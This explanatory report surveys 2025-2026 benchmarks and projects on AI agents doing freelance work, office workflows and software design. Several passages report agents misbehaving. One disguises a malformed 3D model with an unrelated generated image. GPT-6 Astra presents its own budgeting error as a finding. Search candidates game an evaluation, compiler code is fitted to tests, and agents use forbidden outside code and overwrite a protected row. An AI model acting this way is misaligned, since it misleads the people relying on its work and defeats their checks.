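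Its questions should also change. In the first month, it might reasonably ask where to find the targets. By the sixth, it should ask about things the manager hasn't already explained, such as why two branches have started to record refunds differently. It should also drop rules that no longer apply. If finance changes the refund rule in October, the agent has to use the new rule from then on and point out that the figures are no longer directly comparable with last October's.

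Once or twice a year, the manager could give the same month's data to the experienced agent and to a new copy without its notes. A colleague would grade both reports without knowing which was which. If the colleague consistently saw no difference across several of these tests, the agent's experience would be adding little. If the supplier had also retrained the agent on the firm's work, the manager could test a third copy with the notes but the original weights. If its report were as good as the experienced agent's, that would suggest that the useful lessons are in the notes, which the firm could take to another supplier.

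## Testing agents on complete remote assignments

A firm can test an agent on assignments that people have already completed, and researchers do the same on a larger scale. In 2026, the best agents' scores on such tests ranged from under 20 percent to over 70 percent. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers chose the assignments and what they counted as success.

### What makes a test fair

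To test an agent on the sales report, the wholesaler could take twelve past months and recreate what its analyst had at the start of each, including the manager's one-line request, the database as it was that day, the month's emails and both versions of the targets. Making the request clearer or removing the draft targets would make the test easier than the job. The agent also needs the programs the analyst used and enough time and computing to finish. If the firm allows too little time or computing, the agent might score low for that reason alone.

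Managers from other branches would then compare the agent's report for each month with the analyst's, without knowing which was which, and decide whether they would accept each one. If they knew, they might be harsher on the agent or more easily impressed by it. A few of the pairs should contain reports by two different analysts. If the managers reject a quarter of the second analyst's reports, it would be unreasonable to expect the agent's to pass every time.

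Twelve reports can be enough to expose a bad agent, but they are too few to establish that a good one is reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 78 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting all twelve right. To rule out a true rate below 95 percent with the same confidence, the wholesaler would need 59 acceptable reports in a row, which would take almost five years.

### Freelance projects

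The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI, comes fairly close to this design. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, which cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The professionals had spent more than 6,000 hours on these projects, and the median project price was $200. In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape, and asks for a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold.

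Evaluators accept or reject the agent's work as a client would, and give a higher grade to accepted work that is better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of the agent's work they accept. The grading is not blind, because evaluators are told which work is the professional's so they can use it as the reference.

According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge each project, with 94.4 percent agreement. Agreement this high could arise by chance, because almost every project failed when the index began. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time.

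| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5 percent | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 percent | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 percent | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 percent | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8 percent | 38 |

With 38 successes, the success rate could plausibly lie between about 12 and 21 percent, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of projects. Early reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1 percent. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6 percent if the model had failed the rest. The final figure implies that it passed three of the remaining 22.

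Better models probably explain only part of the increase since October 2025. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. It also gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. These changes make the test fairer to the agents, but the older models might have scored higher with them too.

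Scale Labs also classified the failures of the first agents. The most common problem was poor quality, such as childlike drawings, which appeared in 45.6 percent of failures. Work was incomplete in 35.7 percent, as when a video stopped early. Files were corrupt or empty in 17.6 percent, and 14.8 percent had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some projects failed in more than one way.

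Newer agents' failures can be harder to see. Fable 5's ring looks convincing at first glance, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a different bathroom. A client who opened only the picture might have accepted the work.

The index probably overstates agents' abilities in some ways and understates them in others. It excludes projects that require talking to a client. Its briefs also come from the freelancers who did the work, so they contain the information needed to do it, unlike the wholesaler's one-line request. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end development, the parts of a software system that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily check it in a web browser. Programming is one of current agents' strengths, so including this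 work might have raised the score. Without it, the index is also very weak evidence about systems architecture design.

The freelancers also chose which work to sell, and may have picked projects they were proud of. Another competent freelancer would probably fail to match some of these, so the human baseline for the 15.8 percent score is likely to be below 100 percent. Anthropic has released stronger models since July, including Fable 5.2, so the current rate is probably higher.

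### Full and partial completion

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) tests whether agents can complete 108 computer workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges and looking up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that affects the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent should resolve by asking a simulated user.

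Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, such as a correct amount or an attached receipt. Epoch AI defines full completion as the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score as the average share of checkpoints it meets. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the paper, fully completed 20.6 percent of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 percent. Each completed task contributes a score of 1, so the average score on the others was

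(0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206) = 0.43

On average, then, the agent met less than half the requirements of the tasks it failed. A better agent could have a high partial score and still fail often. If each task had 27 checkpoints and the agent had an independent 95 percent chance of passing each one, its average partial score would be 95 percent, but it would complete only 25 percent of tasks.

Partial scores are useful to researchers who want to see progress and to people who plan to finish the work anyway, but they are a poor guide to automation. A sales report that meets 26 of 27 requirements might have been sent to the wrong inbox. Partial scores can also make agents look more alike than they are. GPT-5.5 came within about five points of Opus 4.8 on the partial score, but Opus completed over 50% more tasks.

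OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 tasks that run offline, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. This score includes partial credit, so the rate of full completion could be anywhere from zero to 72.6 percent. The closest comparison is Opus 4.8's 54.8 percent, but it is a loose one because the tasks are not the same. Astra probably completes more tasks than Opus 4.8 did, but a firm cannot work out how many from this score.

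The agents in the paper could usually click the right button or write working code, but they had more trouble keeping track of what the task required. They completed none of the longest workflows. In a purchasing task, chat messages changed the budget and the permitted suppliers while the agent was working. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one manager's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

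Agents also spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from and repairing errors. Some tasks that people find trivial were difficult for a different reason. One booking website had an advertisement that drifted across the screen, and by the time the agent had located the close button and decided to click it, the advertisement had moved.

### Companies' own work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

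Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead. The two models' work met an average of 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected or revised it on every task. Some of the requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

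For one pilot, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report might lose only a few points for this mistake if graded with a checklist, but anyone who relied on it would have reached a false conclusion.

Fable 5.1 had a different problem with a graphic. Although it had many examples of Epoch's style, it put so much information into the chart that readers would have struggled to understand it, while Epoch's designer produced a simple chart.

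Epoch had removed one task from the test because agents were already good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is stronger evidence of automation than a high score, because an organisation relies on the agent in its daily work. Removing tasks also makes the 65 percent average hard to interpret, because if Epoch keeps removing tasks as agents master them, the average could stay the same while agents take over more of the work.

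A later round included newer models, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and employees might be strict when judging work that could replace their own. But the token-budget mistake would have been serious in any organisation.

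*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published from its own research work. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. An average over all OpenAI's tasks would hide this difference, and even a single "software" category would include both the best and the worst results.

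### Other tests of professional work

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks with verifiable results from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9 percent and an average score of 77.4 percent. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 both pass 43.4 percent, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 percent. Only four tasks separate first place from fourth, so the order could easily change with a slightly different set of tasks.

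GDPx, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is much harder. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, where they expect the most advanced models to be especially valuable. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent when the test appeared on 1 November. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 was at 16.4 percent.

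Safety filters make certain models refuse some GDPx tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Counting these refusals as failures, as the main score does, is reasonable for a company that needs the work done, but it understates what the models can do.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, is closer to everyday office work. Professionals compare a model's deliverable with a person's without knowing which is which. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as near human parity on GDPval, while no agent could complete more than 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. They attributed the difference largely to GDPval's focus on tasks shared by many professions, such as writing and web research. The freelance projects also include animation, product design and architecture.

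A newer test simulates whole working days. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that 18 models each had to handle changing responsibilities over nine simulated hours while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, but 13 models completed fewer than 20 percent. A company that tried only one of those 13 might have concluded that no agent could do the work.

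### Why the scores differ

| Test | Leading result | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues) | Fable 5: 15.8 percent | Projects a reasonable client would accept |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Opus 4.8: 20.6 percent | Tasks with every checkpoint met |
| Agents' Last Exam (Snorkel AI) | Gemini 4 Carbon: 45.9 percent | Tasks passed |
| GDPx (Kan and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3 percent | Overall score, with all-or-nothing grading in law and finance |
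| ORGWorld (EconoTimes) | Fable 5.2: 69.6 percent | Simulated workdays completed |
| Epoch's own work (Hong and colleagues) | Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65 percent | Requirements met, though no task was acceptable as submitted |

These results come from different models, but scores vary just as much for a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon completes 55.4 percent of ORGWorld's days, passes 45.9 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and scores 10.9 percent on GDPx. Because the model is the same each time, differences between the tests must account for most of the variation.

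Partial credit explains some of the high scores. On Agents' Last Exam, Carbon's partial-credit score of 77.4 percent would look close to full automation without the pass rate reported beside it. But some strictly graded tests still produce much higher scores than others.

The software an agent has to use also matters. Only 34 percent of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name a graphical program as the main tool, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, and agents can do much of the rest with code and commands. OSWorld's own tasks depend more on operating programs through the screen. The freelance projects add another difficulty because many require the agent to judge its work by eye. An agent can check a sum by calculation, but it can't check that way whether an animation looks professional.

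At work, an agent may also have to notice that its brief is missing something and ask for it. A test that supplies all the necessary information doesn't measure this skill. Even in OSWorld 2.0, only six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent asks the user at the right time. An agent that never asks could therefore lose very little of its score, even though a monthly sales report might depend on asking every time.

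Faulty graders can make scores too high or too low. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but an agent can pass with a driving route if the grader checks only the stops along the way. A grader can also reject correct work because of a harmless difference in format. The researchers looked for both problems by having people solve the tasks independently and inspecting several agents' attempts.

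Wrong passes do the most damage when agents rarely succeed. Suppose a client would accept 5 percent of an agent's work, and the grader accepts all of that but also passes 10 percent of the bad work. The measured rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

or nearly three times the true one. If the client would accept 80 percent, the same fault raises the measured rate only to 82 percent. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge made errors of roughly this size on the freelance projects, which is why people still grade them.

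Outside checks suggest that weak tests are common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI recently reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four. Epoch AI also labels the Remote Labor Index "Not enough info". This gives a buyer reason to inspect some of the actual deliverables, although it is not evidence that the index's scores are wrong.

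### Which work agents can do now

An agent works at a professional standard if the people who commission its work usually accept the first version. It is close to that standard if it often succeeds but fails too often to work without someone repairing the results. The rough summary of current evidence below uses these definitions.

| Present standard | Kind of work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Basic charts | Epoch usually accepts Fable 5.1's first attempt and has partly automated the step |
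| Professional on some assignments | Sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos, advertising images, reports and data retrieval | The few successes in the first freelance tests were concentrated here |
| Close | Checks on AI training runs | OpenAI's agents succeed 79 percent of the time |
| Close | Well-defined coding, data analysis and professional workflows | Models do best on such work at Epoch, and the leaders pass over 40 percent of Agents' Last Exam |
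| Far off | Animation, 3D design and architectural drawings | Fable 5 improved on earlier models but fell short in all three of the Center for AI Safety's published examples |
| Far off | Designing informative experiments and interpreting the results | Agents had promising ideas at Epoch but could not reliably turn them into sound experiments |
| Far off | Inventing new AI training methods | Agents achieved at most 15 percent of the improvement from a method that people had devised |

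In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents fell far short despite running experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing. However, this test covers only one method, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a published success.

The second row of the table is the least certain because Scale Labs reports where the early successes were, but a few good logos do not show that agents can make most logos. The results also come from 2025 models, so some kinds of work those models could not do may now belong in a higher group.

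Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, views current models much more favourably. Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, calls it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He still sees important gaps, but thinks they are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

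That view can be consistent with the low scores. Suppose an assignment needs ten separate skills, and the model has an independent 90 percent chance of being good enough at each. It would match an expert on most of the parts but complete the whole assignment only about 35 percent of the time. A client who commissions the finished work is therefore more likely to run into a weakness than someone who uses the model for one part at a time.

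The sales report contains work from all three groups. An agent can probably make the charts to a professional standard, and it comes close to that standard on the totals if it knows the wholesaler's rules about refunds and cancelled orders. Deciding which cause of a fall in sales deserves the manager's attention is more like interpreting an experiment. The report could be nearly ready to automate if the manager wants only figures and charts, but an analyst still has to write or correct the explanation if the manager relies on it to decide what to do next.

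## Designing system architectures

An architect can test some parts of a system design within seconds. For example, a simulator can replay a day's traffic through a new rule for distributing requests among servers and count the late replies. Other parts, such as the way a large program divides into modules, prove good or bad only when somebody has to change them, perhaps years later. Agents already do well on the parts a computer can test quickly. There is much less evidence that they can design software that stays easy to change.

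### Searching for better designs

Cloud providers rent out spare servers, called spot instances, for 60 to 90 percent less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. A job that loses its server has to be set up again on another one. If the wholesaler copied its data overnight on spot instances, it would need a rule for when to wait for a spot instance and when to pay full price to finish by morning.

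A search program can use a language model to look for a good rule. A researcher supplies a description of the problem, a simple rule that works, and a simulator with records of when spot instances were available. The model rewrites the rule. The simulator tests the new version on the records, rejects it if a job misses its deadline, and otherwise scores it by the money it saves. The search program stores the result and includes some of the earlier rules and their scores in the model's next prompt. This repeats until the budget runs out or the researcher is satisfied. The method depends on its grader, here the simulator, as heavily as reinforcement learning does, but it isn't reinforcement learning because the model's weights don't change.

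Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way. It keeps a varied collection of good programs as well as the best ones, because a program that scores slightly worse now may lead to a better one later. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future Google AI chip.

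Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, applied an open-source version of the method to 11 problems at the University of California, Berkeley. Seven of the results show the range:

| Design problem | Baseline | Result | Search time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use spot instances in one region | Best published rule | 7 percent more savings on average | 5 hours, under $20 |
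| The same across several regions | The published rule, adapted by the researchers | 26 percent lower cost | 1 hour, up to $5 |
| Spreading parts of an AI model over many chips | Unpublished code from a leading AI lab | Equally even, 2 to 5 times faster | 5 hours, under $10 |
| Assigning AI models to chips | Published method | 18.5 percent cheaper | 40 minutes, up to $5 |
| Reordering a database table before a language model reads it | Published method | Similar quality, 3 to 4 times faster | 1 hour, up to $7 |
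| Moving data between cloud providers | Published method | Same cost | 1 hour, up to $5 |
| Compressing an AI model | The researchers' own unfinished work | Similar size, less accurate | 12 hours, up to $20 |

The ranges in the third and fifth rows reflect different figures in different parts of the paper.

The published rule for spot instances, from an award-winning paper, is designed to keep a job progressing steadily. A job that has fallen behind therefore uses any available spot instance, even one that may disappear before the job finishes setting up. The new rule, found in the 389th round of the search, tracks how long recent instances lasted and makes the job wait if they were short-lived and the deadline is far enough away. The researchers could read the code and understand why it worked, which is easier for one small rule than for a whole system.

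The costs in the table cover only the automated search. The researchers also usually spent between a few hours and a few days preparing each problem, and for the spot-instance problem they could reuse the published paper's simulator. Some results may also come from the model's memory of published work. On a database-scheduling problem, the search found the best published method, probably because the model had seen the paper in training. But when the researchers relaxed the problem's constraints, the search found a better method that they had not seen published.

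Agents can also write fast code for GPUs. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that Fable's program for running an AI model was 18.71 times as fast as an optimized version in PyTorch, a standard AI toolkit. Claude Opus 4.8's program was 14.4 times as fast, and GPT-5.5's was 4.34 times as fast. Fable's program combined all the work for each token into one GPU operation, while the other high-scoring programs started between 4 and 14. How to divide this work is a design decision that can be tested by timing the program.

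### When the simulator misleads the search

A search will favor rules that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose the wholesaler's job needs 10 hours of computing and has a 16-hour deadline. Normal servers cost $1 an hour and spot instances cost 30 cents, but each spot instance lasts only 15 minutes and takes 10 minutes to set up. If the simulator leaves out the set-up time, a rule that always uses spot instances appears to finish in 10 hours for $3. In reality, the job makes progress for only 5 of every 15 minutes, so it takes 30 hours, costs $9 and misses its deadline by 14 hours.

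Narrow test data causes a similar problem. When Cheng and colleagues limited the search to one pattern of spot-instance availability, the resulting rule did worse on other patterns. For their main result, they let the search use 30 percent of the records and tested the final rule on the full set, so most of the test data was new to the search. In another experiment, on detecting failures in a group of AI agents, some candidate programs skipped a stage of the evaluation and still scored highly, which is reward hacking even though the model was not being trained.

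One remedy is to test designs in stages, using a quick, rough calculation to eliminate the bad ones, a detailed simulator to compare the better ones, and the real system to test the few that remain. The wholesaler might run the winning rule alongside its current one for several weeks before relying on it.

The method works best on a small, replaceable part with a fast and reliable test. It is less suitable for a protocol that keeps several databases in agreement, because the relevant code is spread across many components and a failure may occur only after a rare combination of events. It also starts after somebody has decided much of the architecture, including that the system needs a scheduler, what information the scheduler receives and what counts as a good schedule.

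### A compiler built by 16 agents

Three projects published in early 2026 gave agents much more of the design work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, without internet access, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three families of processor. The project cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line, not counting Carlini's time.

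Carlini specified some of the design, but put most of the effort into tests and other feedback. The tests included existing collections of compiler tests and new ones for mistakes Carlini saw the agents make. The agents could also compare their work with another compiler, GCC. At one point all 16 agents were stuck on the same Linux bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of Linux and the new compiler only a random selection of files. If Linux failed to run, the new compiler had probably made a mistake in those files, so each agent could work on a different bug.

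Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this, but it still happened frequently when the agents tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. Programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations turned off. For one step in starting Linux, the compiler's output was almost twice the permitted size, so the compiler relied on GCC there.

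Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the project's history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He found a competent textbook design whose basic structure was already present in the first major version. But some choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he doubted that the compiler would work well beyond those tests. He also saw nothing new in the design. Reusing an established design is reasonable for a compiler, since engineers have spent decades working out how its parts should fit together. But it makes the project stronger evidence that agents can implement a known architecture than that they can choose one for an unfamiliar problem.

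### Cursor's browser

The coding-tool company Cursor had agents build a web browser. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week, using trillions of tokens. If a million tokens cost 50 cents, each trillion would cost $500,000.

Cursor's agents began as equals, choosing tasks from a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it, to prevent two from changing it at once. But agents failed to unlock it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which divided up the work, and workers, which each completed one task. This solved most of the coordination problems.

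The developers gave the agents a great deal of information about what a browser should do, including the official web standards and pictures of correctly displayed pages (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The agents' browser could show Wikipedia and CNN, though slowly. It could not run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because one agent had switched it off while others were still building that part. Agents had also borrowed outside code for page layout, although the browser was meant to be built from scratch.

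Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). An outside developer who tried to compile the code got 34 errors, according to emsh.cat. Cursor had deliberately tolerated small errors because requiring every change to be perfect had nearly halted the agents. Lin found that the number of errors stayed roughly constant, but recommended a final round of repairs before release.

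In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that the first version, a simple browser without JavaScript, had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions, which is partly fair, but a good architect would have asked whether the simple version was meant to become a full browser.

In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained parts. This broke most of it, but they had it working again within days. The new structure took much less time to compile, which let the agents work several times faster. At least one benefit of a good architecture, faster work by agents, can therefore show up quickly.

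Cursor's browser may not have needed a million lines of code for its basic features. Willison (2026) describes an engineer who used a single agent to build a basic page renderer in three days, with 20,000 lines of code. The renderer did less than Cursor's browser, but the comparison is a reason not to treat the amount of code as a measure of success.

### OpenAI's product and later projects

OpenAI's project is closer to ordinary business software because people use the product every day. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months of work in which Codex wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. The product has users inside OpenAI and testers outside, and it sometimes breaks and needs fixing. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

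Lopopolo's team grew from three engineers to seven. If it averaged five over the five-month project, the work took 25 person-months, and writing the same product by hand would have taken about 250. Nobody built a handwritten version, so the estimate is hard to check, but even a much smaller saving would be valuable. The engineers directed the agents and guided the work through code changes and automatic tests. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the project, argues that a good scaffold should direct people's attention to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it. The product reached more than a million lines of code, but five months is too short to tell whether its architecture will last.

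Cursor has since offered its long-running agents to customers. According to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, they produce substantially larger code changes. Vals AI tests models by having them build complete web applications and then clicking through the results. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.52 percent, but no model consistently builds applications that pass every test.

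Agents are also improving at changing core parts of existing systems. Cursor's agents spent more than three weeks replacing a framework used throughout the company's product, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the automatic tests but still needed careful review. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9 percent on its internal database migration tasks, compared with 42.7 percent for the previous model. Such tasks matter for architecture because an early mistake does less harm if an agent can easily correct it later.

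### Adding features again and again

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents repeatedly extend their own code, whereas most coding tests end when the program works. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. The tool must support two more programming languages at the second stage and another three at the fifth. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python may have to rebuild much of it.

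At every stage, the agent receives its existing code and the new requirements, but no record of its earlier reasoning. Hidden tests check the new features and all the old ones. None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of the stages. It passed the tests of the main new features at 66.8 percent of the stages, so it usually handled the obvious cases but often missed less common ones or broke older features.

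The researchers also measured the code's structure. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function, a named piece of a program, and rises with every decision the function makes. They gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

They defined "erosion" as the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions together weigh 160 and the large one weighs 200, so erosion is 200/360, or 56 percent. If the agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 69 percent. If it writes three more small functions instead, erosion falls to 49 percent.

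The agents usually expanded the large function. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, writing nearly identical code for each of seven options. Across all problems, the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7, duplication nearly doubled, and the final stage cost 2.2 times as much as the first.

| Measure | Agents' code | 473 human-run projects |
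|---|---|---|
| Wasteful or duplicated lines | 44 percent | 19 percent |
| Erosion | 68 percent | 34 percent |
| Typical rise in wasteful or duplicated lines per step | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77 percent | 53 percent |

The last three rows are a loose comparison, because a step is a complete new feature for the agents but the interval between two randomly chosen versions for the human projects. That interval could contain one small correction or months of work. People had also had time to clean up many of the human projects, while the test gave agents no separate stage for this. Carlini, by contrast, assigned one agent to remove duplicated code from the compiler and another to improve its structure.

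Telling agents to avoid wasteful code and needless complexity helped at first, cutting GPT-5.5's erosion from 49 to 21 percent, but the share of stages at which it passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Even with these instructions, the code in most cases deteriorated about as fast as without them. If less eroded code is easier to extend, agents should have passed more of the later stages, so the measures may not reflect how easy code is to extend. Alternatively, the instructions may have distracted agents from correctness, or three to eight stages may be too few for the benefit to appear.

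Newer models have made little progress on the hardest measure, passing every test at a stage. On the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra does this at 16.33 percent of the stages, three more stages than GPT-5.5. At the same setting, 16 percent of its lines are wasteful or duplicated, which is below the human average, but its erosion is 56 percent. The latest agents seem to have learned to avoid repetition before learning to divide a program well.

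Another benchmark, LibraryDesignBench, tests interfaces directly. Agents design libraries, which are collections of reusable code, and other agents then use them. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 48.9 percent. This test is useful because a confusing interface causes failures immediately, so nobody has to wait years to see the consequences of a design.

### A small booking service

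Suppose the wholesaler wants customers to book delivery slots online. Its brief sets these limits:

- **Load:** 500 requests a second to view slots and 50 to book them when the new week opens on Monday morning.
- **Budget:** $2,000 a month.
- **Failures:** At most 43 minutes of downtime a month, no double bookings and no lost bookings after the customer has received confirmation.

An agent might propose one program running on several identical servers, with a main database and a standby copy. If one server can handle 300 requests a second, two can handle a peak of 550. But if either fails, the other will receive nearly twice as many requests as it can handle. With three servers, the two that remain after one fails can still handle 600.

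The database locks a slot for about 10 milliseconds while it makes a booking, so it can process about 100 attempts a second for a single slot. This is enough even if every customer wants the same one. A rule in the database forbids two bookings for one slot, so a bug elsewhere in the program cannot cause a double booking. To avoid losing bookings, the service confirms a booking only after both databases have saved it.

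The standby also limits downtime. Restoring a single database from a backup might take two hours, which is almost three months of allowed downtime, while switching to the standby might take a minute. The service costs $1,500 a month, at $150 for each server, $400 for each database and $250 for everything else. A complete second copy in another region would double that and exceed the budget.

| Choice | Can a load test settle it? | What else matters |
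|---|---|---|
| Three servers instead of two | Yes, with one server switched off | Nothing, if the stated load is right |
| Confirm only after both databases have saved | Yes, by stopping the main database and counting lost bookings | Whether to stop taking bookings while the standby is down |
| Show availability that may be five seconds old | Partly, because the test measures the time saved | **Unstated need:** how customers react when a slot has just gone |
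| One program instead of separate services for slots, customers and invoices | No, both can pass | **Staff and future changes:** how many developers will work on it, and on which parts |
| Store a slot as a fixed hour instead of a start and end time | No | **Future changes:** whether some deliveries will need three hours |
| Run the database instead of renting one that a provider maintains | No | **Staff:** who can repair it on a Monday morning |
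| Delete cancelled bookings | No | **Unstated need:** whether the manager wants to know why customers cancel |

A search program could improve the first three choices, for instance by finding the cheapest servers that meet the limits. The other four would hardly affect the results of a load test, but some would be hard to reverse. If the service stores every slot as a fixed hour, allowing three-hour deliveries later could require changing the database, the booking page and every program that reads the bookings. If it deletes cancelled bookings, changing the design later won't recover them.

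### Training on simulated changes

Developers could try to create the missing reward by simulating future changes to the software. One agent would design the booking service without knowing what those changes would be. Other agents would then modify it to meet a series of new requirements, such as longer deliveries, a second depot and a cancellation fee. The original design would earn a higher reward if those agents made the changes correctly and with little effort. SlopCodeBench already comes close to this, except that the same model makes the changes and nobody uses the scores for training. Replication training, by contrast, would reward an agent for matching the behavior of a finished program, however the agent structured its own code.

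The computing would be affordable. At its highest setting on the SlopCodeBench leaderboard, Astra costs $3.87 per stage, or about $21 for an average problem, so 64 attempts at one such problem would cost roughly $1,350. But because no model in the original study solved a whole problem, developers would have to reward progress at each stage.

The number of changes simulated would affect which design is cheaper overall. Suppose a quick design costs $5 to build and five successive changes cost $4, $5, $6, $8 and $10. A more careful design costs $8 to build, and every change costs $4. After one change, the quick design is cheaper, at $9 against $12. After five, the quick design has cost $38 and the careful one $28. An agent trained on one or two changes could learn to take shortcuts, while one trained on twenty might learn to prepare for changes that are never needed.

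Lattner doubts that automation will extend this far. He thinks agents do best when success is clear and measurable, but good design is hard to quantify, and nobody has a test for an idea that doesn't exist yet. Deciding what to build and how to manage its complexity therefore becomes more important as code gets easier to write. Lattner also expects engineers at his company, Modular, to understand and take responsibility for AI-written code as they would for their own.

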